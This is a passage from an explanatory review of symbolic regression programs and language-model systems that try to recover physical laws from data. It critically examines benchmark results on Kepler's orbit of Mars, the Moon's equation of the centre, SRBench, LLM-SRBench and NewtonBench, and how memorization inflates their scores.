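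The limit assumes normally distributed noise in the output and a program that uses only the data and a general prior. Subject knowledge can make the true formula more probable in advance, which reduces Δ. If Δ falls from 10 to 2, the limit for 100 rows rises from 2.1δ to about 5δ.

### Adding known theory

Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe two systems, AI Descartes and AI Hilbert, that supplement the data with laws scientists already accept. AI Descartes uses symbolic regression to produce candidate formulas, then an automated theorem prover checks whether each one follows from the known laws. If a candidate does not follow exactly, the program measures how far it is from a formula that does. This could help with Kepler's planets, where a formula containing a hyperbolic tangent had an R² of 1.00, because Newton's laws imply Kepler's law but not that formula.

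AI Hilbert combines the two steps. It writes laws as polynomials and looks for one that is close both to the data and to the consequences of the theory. Suppose the known laws are F − ma = 0 for a force and ar − v² = 0 for motion in a circle. Then

r(F − ma) + m(ar − v²) = Fr − mv²

Both brackets on the left are zero, so Fr = mv². The multipliers r and m serve as a proof that a computer can check. AI Hilbert searches for such multipliers by optimization, using a theorem called the Positivstellensatz, which also covers inequalities.

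Theory rules out most formulas, so a few noisy measurements may be enough to choose among the rest. But neither program took part in the 2021 experiment, and there is no solution rate under noise to compare with those of the other programs. Both programs also need a theory to start from. If that theory is incomplete or wrong, they can still return a formula that does not follow from it, but the theory misdirects the search.

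### Which program to use

The table suggests where to start, based on comparisons from 2025 and 2026. "Exact" means the program recovered the formula, and "accurate" means only that the formula predicted well. Rates from different rows of the table are not comparable, because the problems, the number of data points and the information given to the programs differ. All the data are artificial, and the "Feynman" rows use the original database with its convenient ranges.

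| Data | Program to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with about 1,000 rows | Vitrify Exact Learning, or AI Feynman if the formula is likely to split into parts | Feynman problems in SRBench: 74.1% and 55.8% exact |
| Clean, with very few rows and a short formula | UDFS or PySR | 40 Feynman equations, five points per input dimension: 100% and 96.5% exact |
| Noisy, with known units | QDSR, or PhySO | 117 Feynman formulas, noise of 0.1: 79.4% exact for QDSR |
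| Noisy, without units | EditSR | Feynman problems in SRBench: above 50% exact at every noise level tested |
| Noisy rates of change in a system of two quantities | RASR | Strogatz problems, 10% noise: 65.0% accurate |
| Six or more inputs, where prediction matters most | Flash-ANSR, or Operon | Feynman problems, average over four noise levels: 54.1% and 46.8% accurate |
| A few hundred noisy rows | Bomarito and Leser's sampler | 12 difficult Feynman problems, 500 rows, 10% noise: overfitted 5 |
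| About 20 noisy rows | Bomarito and Leser's sampler, treating its formulas as guesses | Seven short formulas: better single formula than ERRLESS in six |
| Few rows, but a well-established theory | AI Descartes or AI Hilbert | No comparable solution rate |

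## Recovering laws from real measurements

In most of the tests so far, a computer generated the data table from the formula that the program was supposed to find. With real observations, someone first has to choose which quantities to include, where to measure angles from and which functions to allow, and these choices can give the program much of the law in advance.

### The orbit of Mars

Udrescu and Tegmark introduced their program with Kepler's discovery that Mars moves on an ellipse, but they did not report trying to repeat it. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, ran AI Feynman on 180 rows from the *Rudolphine Tables*, which Kepler published in 1627. Each row gives the distance r between Mars and the Sun, in units of the Earth–Sun distance, and the angle θ that Mars has travelled since its farthest point from the Sun. In these coordinates, an ellipse with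 the Sun at one focus has the formula

r = p/(1 − e cos θ)

The constant p sets the size of the orbit, and the eccentricity e measures how far it is from a circle.

Khoo and colleagues varied whether to replace the angle with its sine and cosine and whether to forbid exponentials and logarithms, and ran all four combinations. The table shows the most accurate formula from each run, with the errors converted from bits to Earth–Sun distances.

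| Inputs | Exponentials and logarithms | Most accurate formula | Typical error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Allowed | 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67 | 0.001 | 12 minutes |
| sin θ, cos θ | Allowed | (0.66243 − 0.06129 cos θ)^(−1.0013) | 0.000004 | 24 minutes |
| θ | Forbidden | 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67 | 0.001 | 10 minutes |
| sin θ, cos θ | Forbidden | (0.66242 − 0.06129 cos θ)^(−1.0013) | 0.000004 | 20 minutes |

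The program found the ellipse only when it received cos θ as a column. The problem is then easy because 1/r is a constant minus a multiple of cos θ, so inverting r and fitting a degree-1 polynomial solves it without a neural network. Starting from θ is much harder, probably because the formula has two unknown constants and brute-force search solves for only one.

Forbidding exponentials made less difference, since the program had already found the ellipse without that restriction. It did remove a close rival, 1.514e^(0.093 cos θ), which is nearly the same as an ellipse when the eccentricity is small. Khoo and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing out that an exponential can't take a quantity with units, but cos θ has no units, so this argument doesn't rule out the rival.

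The exponent of −1.0013 results from a flaw in the fitting. Both successful runs also returned a formula with an exponent of exactly −1, but its typical error was 0.0008, almost 200 times larger, because the program had changed the exponent without refitting the other two constants. Refitting them would have removed nearly all of the error. The formula gives an eccentricity of 0.0925, compared with NASA's modern value of 0.0934.

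A more serious problem is that the table does not contain observations. Khoo and colleagues write that it assumes only a flat orbit around the Sun. However, Kepler announced the ellipse in 1609, 18 years before he published the tables, and the numbers show that he used it to calculate them. The first column of his table is the eccentric anomaly E, an angle that astronomers use to calculate positions on an ellipse. The distance is then r = a(1 + e cos E), where a is half the length of the orbit. With a = 1.5235 and e = 0.09265, this reproduces Kepler's distances almost to the last digit:

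| E | Distance in Kepler's table | 1.5235(1 + 0.09265 cos E) |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.59407 | 1.59408 |
| 62° | 1.58977 | 1.58977 |
| 90° | 1.52350 | 1.52350 |
| 92° | 1.51857 | 1.51857 |

AI Feynman therefore recovered the ellipse from data that Kepler had generated with the same ellipse. The only noise was rounding in the fifth decimal place, so the test is more like one from the Feynman database than like Kepler's work.

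### Starting from the view from Earth

Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up with the same main title, *Celestial Machine Learning*, started from the positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth in 1601 and 1602, taken from NASA's Horizons system, a modern astronomical almanac. They wanted the program to find on its own that the orbit is simplest when viewed from the Sun and that it lies in a plane.

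They converted the positions to coordinates centred on the Sun, on Earth and on Mars, ran AI Feynman on each version, and merged the three lists of formulas. With x, y and z coordinates, seven of the nine formulas on the merged Pareto frontier used the Sun-centred version. But the output column in every run was the distance from Mars to the Sun. This choice favoured the Sun-centred version, where the distance is √(x² + y² + z²) for any orbit, by Pythagoras's theorem. One of the seven formulas was √(x² + 1.178y²), which is roughly the same expression with z replaced by a multiple of y.

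Pythagoras's theorem probably caused trouble again when the researchers gave the program flat, Sun-centred coordinates. They interpreted the first formulas it returned as a circle. These formulas have errors of about 10⁻⁹, while the distance of Mars from the Sun varies by about 0.28, so they can't describe a circle around the Sun. They were almost certainly versions of r = √(x² + y²). The researchers then removed r from the table and asked for y in terms of x, which gave

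y = √(2.28 − 0.28x − 0.99x²)

This is an ellipse. Khoo and colleagues give its eccentricity as 0.0997, which is about 7% too high. The eccentricity is hard to measure from the shape alone because the orbit of Mars is only 0.4% narrower than it is long.

They also tried angles and distances. The most accurate formulas had a sine as well as a cosine in the denominator, for example

r = 1/(0.0274 sin θ + 0.0555 cos θ + 0.6639)

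They treated the sine as a displacement, shifted the data to remove it, and ran the program again. The new formula had only a cosine, but its eccentricity was 0.0831, about 11% too low. The second run was unnecessary because a sine plus a cosine of the same angle is a single cosine with a shifted angle, so the first formula already described an ellipse, turned by about 26°. Its eccentricity is √(0.0274² + 0.0555²)/0.6639, or about 0.093, which is almost exactly right.

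### The Moon's equation of the centre

The Moon moves fastest when it is closest to Earth and slowest when it is farthest away. The equation of the centre gives the angle by which it is ahead of or behind an imaginary Moon that moves at a constant speed. If M is the angle the imaginary Moon has travelled since the closest point and v is the angle the real Moon has travelled, then

v − M = (2e − e³/4 + …) sin M + (5e²/4 − …) sin 2M + …

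The Moon's eccentricity is about 0.0549, so the first term reaches 0.11 radians (6.3°) and the second only 0.004.

Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, used hourly positions of the Moon for 2024 from the Horizons system, nearly 8,800 rows. They prepared the data in several steps:

- They projected the positions onto the plane that fits them best.
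- They divided the year into 14 cycles of the Moon's distance from Earth.
- They calculated M from the time since the closest approach in each cycle.
- They calculated v with Kepler's first two laws, which describe the ellipse and how the speed changes along it.
- They subtracted M from v to get the output column.

The fourth step calculates the output using Kepler's first two laws. The equation of the centre follows from those laws, so the output already contains it.

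AI Feynman received M alone in the first run, M with only trigonometric functions in the second, and sin M, sin 2M and sin 3M in the third. The first two runs returned formulas of the wrong form, such as M/(M² + 2) − 0.22 and −0.4M. The third returned 0.1095 sin M, which implies an eccentricity of 0.0548, within 0.3% of the correct value.

By then, the program only had to find a coefficient, because sin M was one of its input columns. An ordinary linear fit to the three columns would have estimated the first three terms of the series. The third run also returned 0.1143 sin M and 0.1147 sin M, which fit slightly better but imply eccentricities of about 0.057. Shah and colleagues preferred 0.1095 sin M because it implies an eccentricity closest to the known value. Nobody could choose this way if the law were unknown.

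The fit is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues give 0.1095 sin M an error of 25.8 bits. If they used AI Feynman's usual scale, the typical error is about 0.056 radians, as large as the typical value of the formula. If the output really were the equation of the centre, predicting zero in every row would do about as well. The wrong formula M/(M² + 2) − 0.22 has an error of 23.0 bits, or about 0.008 radians on the same scale. There may be a mistake in the output column or in the scores, and the correct-looking coefficient is weak evidence until someone explains why the wrong formula has the lower error.

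Shah and colleagues suggest that the program missed the smaller terms because the Sun's pull disturbs the Moon by similar amounts. This explanation is reasonable for measured angles but less convincing here, because Kepler's first two laws do not include those disturbances.

### Laws found in actual measurements

Stronger evidence comes from AI Descartes, the program that checks its formulas against known theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, gave it measured masses, distances and orbital periods, and looked for Kepler's third law:

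period = √[4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))]

For the planets of the solar system, the program found that the period, in thousands of days, is √(0.1319d³). This is accurate to 0.7% but leaves out the masses. The formula can fit the data without them because every planet orbits the Sun and even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. For pairs of stars with similar masses, the program found √[d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)], which includes both masses, as the full law does.

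A much longer candidate fit the star data better than that formula, with a maximum error of 0.15% compared with 0.53% for the correct form. To choose between them, Cornelio and colleagues extended the range of each variable tenfold and checked whether each formula still agreed with Newton's laws. Only the shorter one did for all three variables.

Cornelio and colleagues also used data from atomic clocks, which tick more slowly when they move. Einstein's formula for the relative change is √(1 − v²/c²) − 1. The program found a constant times v², with a constant about 1% larger than in the low-speed approximation, −v²/(2c²). The clocks moved so slowly compared with light that the square root could hardly be detected in their data. In a third test, the program found p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) for the amount of methane that sticks to a mineral surface at pressure p. A theorem prover confirmed that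 this form follows from the accepted theory, although other candidates fitted the data better.

### Twelve small tables

The 2025 edition of SRBench tested 25 programs on 12 problems from physics and astronomy, along with 12 tables that have no known law. Seven of the physics and astronomy problems use real measurements, and the other five use computer-generated data with added noise. For each problem, Aldeia and colleagues list the formula closest to the accepted one, with its R² in the last column.

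| Problem | Rows | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler: length of a planet's year | 6 | Measured | 1.00 |
| Bode: spacing of the planets | 8 | Measured | 1.00 |
| Absorption | 14 | Measured | 1.00 |
| Tully–Fisher: rotation and brightness of galaxies | 18 | Measured | 0.93 |
| Leavitt: period and brightness of pulsating stars | 26 | Measured | 0.97 |
| Schechter: number of galaxies by brightness | 27 | Generated, 20% noise | 1.00 |
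| Ideal gas | 30 | Generated, 10% noise | 0.99 |
| Newton: gravitation | 30 | Generated, 10% noise | 0.90 |
| Hubble: speed and distance of galaxies | 32 | Measured | 0.86 |
| Rydberg: light from hydrogen | 50 | Generated, 1% noise | 1.00 |
| Planck: radiation from a hot body | 100 | Generated, 10% noise | 1.00 |
| Supernovae | 236 | Measured | 1.00 |

Each program ran 30 times on each table, on one processor core, with up to six hours to choose its settings and one hour for the final search. A quarter of the rows served as test data, which leaves only one or two of Kepler's six planets for testing. With 25 programs and 30 runs each, some formula is likely to predict so few points well by luck.

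ITEA, which mutates formulas and fits their coefficients with linear equations, was the only program to recover an accepted law. It found Leavitt's law, in which a star's brightness depends on the logarithm of its period. Operon found reasonable alternatives to Schechter's formula, with similar length and accuracy. For Hubble's law and the Tully–Fisher relation, the closest formulas differed from the accepted ones by only a few edits. On the 12 tables without a known law, the genetic programs Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the best at prediction.

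The closest formula for Newton's law of gravitation was

0.34m₁/(0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13

One formula leaves out the distance between the bodies and has the second mass in the denominator, yet its R² is 0.90. For almost every problem, no program found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one.

Aldeia and colleagues made several laws harder to find by standardizing every column of the benchmark's data. Subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation adds constants to a product such as m₁m₂. A linear relation stays linear, which may be why the programs came closest on the simplest relations.

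AI Feynman is not among the 25 programs, and Aldeia and colleagues do not say why. According to the SRBench website, the new edition includes all 14 programs from 2021, but the site's own list leaves out AI Feynman and three others. Maintenance may be the reason, since Aldeia and colleagues had to fix bugs in most of the programs they tested and found that few were still being maintained. They propose removing neglected programs that perform poorly, but only as a rule for the future. The 25 programs do include uDSR, which reuses AI Feynman's method of splitting problems.

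### The search for an unknown law

Udrescu and Tegmark hoped that a computer would one day use symbolic regression to discover a useful new physics formula. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022), such programs had already found unknown relationships in real data, including how turbulence affects the atmosphere and how dark matter clusters.

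Whether such results fulfil the hope depends on what counts as a physics formula. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, doubt that symbolic regression will produce a new fundamental law comparable to general relativity, because physicists may already have found many such laws. They expect more from applying it to systems of many simple interacting parts, such as galaxies, superconductors and turbulent fluids, where physicists often know the laws for the parts but can't derive a formula for the whole.

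Some of the new formulas replace slow computer simulations. Bartlett developed formulas for how matter clusters on the largest scales in the universe. Bartlett and colleagues describe them as far more effective than existing neural networks for the same task, though this assessment is not independent. The formulas are new and useful, but they approximate the predictions of a known theory.

*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (Xia and Zhang, 2026) makes a claim closer to what Udrescu and Tegmark had in mind. It describes a program that builds a law in steps by combining simple relations that already have a physical meaning. The program retraced the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation. Xia and Zhang then applied it to turbulent convection in a fluid heated from below, flow through a circular pipe and a laser striking metal. They report that it improved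 the classical scaling theories, which describe how a quantity such as heat flow grows as conditions change.

Better scaling formulas for these systems would be new and useful. But the improvement is Xia and Zhang's own finding, and other researchers would need to test the formulas on new measurements, preferably outside the range the program used.

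## Language models that propose equations

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. That text includes textbooks and scientific papers, so the model was trained on many formulas before it is given a new table of data. Since 2024, several programs have used language models to propose candidate formulas, instead of mutating trees or trying every string in turn as older programs do.

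### How LLM-SR works

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, describe a program that many later ones extend. The user supplies a table and a short description of the problem, for example that the output is the growth rate of bacteria and the inputs include temperature and acidity. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the description, the scoring code and two earlier formulas, and asks the language model for a better one.
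2. The model writes four formulas as short Python functions. Each can have up to ten constants, which the model leaves blank.
3. An optimizer fits the constants to the data and calculates the mean squared error.
4. Formulas that beat the best one so far go into a store. The program draws the examples for the next prompt from this store, favouring accurate and short formulas.

The store holds ten separate populations. Every four hours the program erases the worst five and restarts each with a good formula from one of the other five, which keeps the search from settling on one form too early.

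The prompt contains no rows of the table, so the model's only information about the data is which earlier formulas fit it well. The model also doesn't have to guess the constants, which are fitted separately. But a good formula can score poorly if its constants are badly fitted, as the SAGE-Fit experiments showed for LLM-SR.

Shojaee and colleagues tested the program on four problems. With the language model GPT-3.5, it predicted better than six other programs on all four, including PySR and uDSR. It ran for about 2,500 rounds, or 10,000 formulas, while the rival search programs ran for more than two million iterations. One problem was an invented oscillator with position x and velocity v:

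dv/dt = F sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δxe^(γx)

The table shows how removing parts of the program affected the error on this problem. Each error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Version | Error in the fitted time range | Error at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
| Without the description of the problem | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
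| Without repeated improvement | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Without separate fitting of constants | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PySR, for comparison | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Removing the description made the error about 200 times larger, so knowledge of oscillators helped. Even without the description, LLM-SR did slightly better than PySR. Fitting the constants separately mattered far more than the description.

### Knowledge from text and knowledge from tests

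AI Feynman also narrows the search, but it does so using patterns in the data. On the oscillator, its sum test could separate the time t from x and v, but it would not then be able to separate x from v, because they share the term βxv. The remaining expression is long and has four unknown constants, and the brute-force search solves for only one. LLM-SR instead built its formula from a driving force, a damping force and a restoring force, which is how textbooks describe an oscillator.

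A language model can therefore help where the structure tests fail, namely on long formulas in one variable, terms that share a variable, and constants in the middle of a formula. But it relies on the description of the data. If someone renamed the columns x₁, x₂ and x₃, AI Feynman's symmetry and separability tests would give the same results, while the language model would lose most of the information it uses to propose an equation. Language models are also harder to test, because their training text may already contain the answer.

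### Evidence that models recite the Feynman equations

Shojaee and colleagues first measured how predictable the equations were to Mixtral, an open language model. They gave it the description of a problem and calculated the perplexity of the correct equation:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the equation, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after seeing the earlier ones. The perplexity is 2 if every probability is 1/2, and 10 if every probability is 1/10. The median perplexity was much lower for the Feynman equations than for the newly invented problems. This difference alone is weak evidence of memorization, because the Feynman equations are also simpler and more conventional.

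The search itself gave stronger evidence. LLM-SR reached low errors on Feynman problems in fewer than 20 rounds, and often in one. For the brightness of two overlapping light waves, the correct formula is

I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ

The model's first answer was p₀√(I₁I₂) cos δ + p₁I₁ + p₂I₂ + p₃, which leaves the optimizer to find the constants 2, 1, 1 and 0. The prompt contained no data, so the model can't have found this structure in the table. It either reproduced the formula from its training data or derived it from the description.

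A high recovery rate on the Feynman database means something different for a language model than for AI Feynman, because the language model may recognize a law instead of inferring it from the data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that the same applies to SRBench and to the rebuilt Feynman problems. Changing the ranges and units does not help if the model recognizes the law from the variables' names.

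### LLM-SRBench

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 problems that are harder to recite. They made 111 of them by solving Feynman equations for a different variable. One equation gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = m(ω² + ω₀²)x²/4

Solving it for ω gives

ω = √[4E/(mx²) − ω₀²]

The law is the same, but the second form is less likely to appear in a textbook. This procedure produced 471 candidates. The researchers dropped 53 that an algebra program could not solve and 307 that were more complex than the original equations usually are.

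The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemical reaction, for example, the familiar term −kA makes the reaction rate proportional to the concentration A, and an invented term might be kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model GPT-4o generated the terms and checked whether each combination was new, and two experts reviewed the results. GPT-4o also graded whether a program's answer had the right form, ignoring the values of constants. Its grades matched those of human judges on 123 of 130 answers.

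The table gives the best original results in each group. "Accurate" means that no prediction was off by more than 10%.

| Problems | Number | Best share with the right form | Best share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged Feynman equations | 111 | 31.5% | 50.5% |
| Chemistry | 36 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Biology | 24 | 25.3% | 58.3% |
| Physics | 43 | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| Materials | 25 | 28.1% | 88.3% |

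LLM-SR had the best recovery rate on the rearranged equations, and LaSR, which adds a language model to PySR, had the best on the materials problems, at 28.1%. The paper's introduction gives that figure as the best score on all the invented problems, but its results show that it applies only to materials. Across all 128 invented problems, the best combination of program and model found the right form for only about 17.

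Rearranging an equation does not fully prevent recitation. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, got 8 of the 111 rearranged equations (7.2%) right without any data. On average, programs also did much worse on the rearranged equations than on original Feynman equations of the same length. This fits the memorization explanation, but the researchers had excluded problems that a language model could solve without data, which would also widen the gap.

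### Scores from 2026

*Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports the year's highest recovery rate for the rearranged equations. Its program, KeplerAgent, uses a language model to choose and configure other tools, including PySR. KeplerAgent found 35.1% of the equations in a single run and 42.3% when it could keep the most accurate result of three runs. PySR alone, which has no knowledge of science, found 37.8%. LLM-SR, which had led the original comparison, found 31.5%, though that figure comes from the original experiment, which used a different judge. The language model's clearest contribution was speed, since one run of KeplerAgent took about four minutes per problem, compared with 41 for PySR.

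The choice of judge may affect reported recovery rates as much as the choice of program. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, to compare formulas and corrected a common mistake in which the judge altered the constants of the true equation. After these changes, the methods it compared had recovery rates in the single digits on LLM-SRBench.

Papers on other new programs mainly report how well the formulas fit. *A-SR* (2026) coordinates several language-model agents and had mixed results, with the best version depending on the model and the subject. *L2G-SR*, with two small open models, has the best fit in its comparison on all five groups of problems. In the same comparison, a baseline called LLMDirect fitted 34.2% of the rearranged equations to within 1%, the same share as LLM-SR with the same model. In LLM-SRBench, direct prompting of that model had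 fitted only 1.8%, even at the looser limit of 10%, so results from different studies are hard to compare even when the problems are the same.

Some programs also retrain the language model during the search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one, PiT-PO, in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*. It rewards the model for accurate and short formulas. Once a formula fits reasonably well, PiT-PO also penalizes inconsistent units. A further penalty applies only to the part of a formula that seems unnecessary. In 0.5mv² + 0.001m, for example, the second coefficient is only 0.2% of the sum of the two coefficients, so the penalty could apply to just the symbols in that term. PiT-PO recovered more equations than any other method in the paper's comparison.

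A term with a small coefficient can still be important. The first relativistic correction to kinetic energy, 3mv⁴/(8c²), has a coefficient of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in SI units. Unless someone rescaled the data first, PiT-PO's rule would penalize this term even for particles near the speed of light.

Most of these results come from small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Qwen with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They show how search methods compare but give little evidence of what the strongest models can do.

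### Symmetry tests as a tool

KeplerAgent appears to be the only one of these systems that runs a symmetry test like AI Feynman's. Its symmetry tool works only on differential equations. It trains a small surrogate network to predict the rates of change, then searches for a transformation, such as a rotation, that preserves the relationship between the variables and their rates of change. The tool can find any symmetry that a matrix describes, whereas AI Feynman checks a fixed list of transformations.

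The agent passes the result to PySINDy, a program that builds equations from a list of possible terms. Suppose the list for two variables contains x, y, x², xy and y². Two equations then have ten unknown coefficients. If the tool finds a rotational symmetry, the equations must have the form

dx/dt = ax + by and dy/dt = −bx + ay

which leaves only two.

For ordinary formulas, the agent can restrict PySR's search to a certain form, such as f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃). This uses separability, but the agent relies on plots, summary statistics and the model's general knowledge instead of testing for it as AI Feynman does.

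Yang and colleagues tested the agent on ten systems of two differential equations each. It recovered 75% of the equations from clean data, compared with 40% for PySR and 30% for LLM-SR. With noise, the rates were 45%, 15% and 10%. The symmetry tool may explain part of the gain, but how much is unknown because the comparison doesn't include a version of the agent without it. It also doesn't include PySINDy alone, which might do well on these systems even without a language model.

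The tool relies on a surrogate network, as AI Feynman does, so the more accurate network that Ibata and colleagues designed might improve it too.

### Noise and small tables

On the original Feynman problems, language models seem to tolerate noise very well. Song, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, tested IdeaSearchFitter, in which a language model first explains an idea in words and then writes it as a formula:

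| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaSearchFitter | 82.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 71.7% |
| PySR | 48.3% | 34.2% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| AI Feynman | 53.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.8% |

But IdeaSearchFitter receives the names and units of the variables. If the language model can produce a memorized law from these, noise hardly matters, because the program only needs enough data to pick the right formula from a few good candidates. The results are useful for someone whose law resembles a known one, but they do not show that the program could find an unfamiliar law in noisy data.

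The comparison with AI Feynman is also uneven. Song and colleagues took AI Feynman's rates from SRBench, which scales noise to the root mean square of the output. They scaled their noise to the output's standard deviation, which is smaller. For the formula mgz with inputs between 1 and 5, this makes their noise about 40% weaker.

Few tests have a lower risk of recitation. Shojaee and colleagues added noise to only one problem, the oscillator above, and LLM-SR's predictions stayed more accurate than PySR's at moderate noise levels, but they did not measure whether either method recovered the equation. KeplerAgent's tests on ten noisy systems are better evidence, though the set is small. LLM-SRBench's invented problems have 5,000 simulated rows each and no added noise.

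There is even less evidence on small tables. No published test seems to cut the number of rows step by step for a language-model system, as Udrescu and Tegmark did for AI Feynman. Song and colleagues did use eight real tables with no known law, some of them small. For the yield of a vineyard, IdeaSearchFitter found

yield = 6.93 log(4.5a + b) − 3.27

where b is the harvest of 1990 and a that of the year before. Its error on held-out data was 0.113 of the variance, compared with 0.160 for PySR, and AI Feynman returned no formula. On all eight tables together, though, IdeaSearchFitter and PySR did about equally well.

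In a harder test, from particle physics, Song and colleagues looked for formulas that describe how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. No exact formula for this is known. They fitted data at energies of 2 to 5 GeV and checked the predictions at 100 GeV. For one type of particle, IdeaSearchFitter's error score was 37 and PySR's was 129. A score of about 1 would mean agreement within the uncertainties, so even IdeaSearchFitter's formula was far from exact. The prompts mentioned the theory of how this division of momentum changes with energy, so knowledge from text improved the prediction without supplying the whole answer.

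### Tests where the model chooses the experiments

In all these tests, someone else chose the data, whereas a scientist can also design experiments. AI Feynman performs poorly when its table lacks the right points, so being able to request more data could matter a great deal. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task uses an altered law, as if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The model chooses input values, receives the output and tries to work out the formula.

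NewtonBench leaves out some of the difficulty of real research because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the model is given the variables that matter. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) explains that one of the benchmark's error measures ignores the sign of the output, so a formula that gives −3 wherever the answer is 3 would get a perfect score on that measure. A language model judges whether the formula itself is correct.

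Noise is a serious problem here too. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that even slight noise halved their performance. The losses on the Feynman problems were much smaller, as one would expect if recitation protects a model from noise. Researchers still often leave noise out of their tests. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026), for example, ran all 324 tasks without it.

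Wiemann and colleagues built a harder test with 22 simulated worlds. Some contain invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. The model places particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives their velocities and positions, with 5% noise in the positions. It can repeat this for several rounds before it submits a law, written as a program, and an explanation in words. The model passes if the law predicts new motion with a squared error below 10% of the variance and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

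| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5, the best open model | 4.5% | 9.1% |

These were leading models in May 2026, at their default settings, and newer ones may do better. Both closed models did better when they chose the experiments than when the starting positions were random, but this made little difference for the open models. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16 rounds. An older Claude model judged the explanations and could have favoured Opus 4.7, but it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations in the shorter tests.

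Unlike a program that works from a fixed dataset, the models could choose their experiments, which sometimes made up for noise. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 gave good explanations even at 50% noise because it recognized the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with two particles, both models' explanations became much worse above 20% noise.

Many of the failures came from running too few experiments. In one case, the model did not measure at enough different times to detect that a force was changing. No formula search could have corrected this, because the data did not contain the pattern.

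Even in these worlds, the prompt tells the model that there is a law to find and that physics may differ from ours. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) removes both hints. Its test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated world with no research task and checks whether the model notices something unusual, decides to investigate, and establishes the altered law by experiment.
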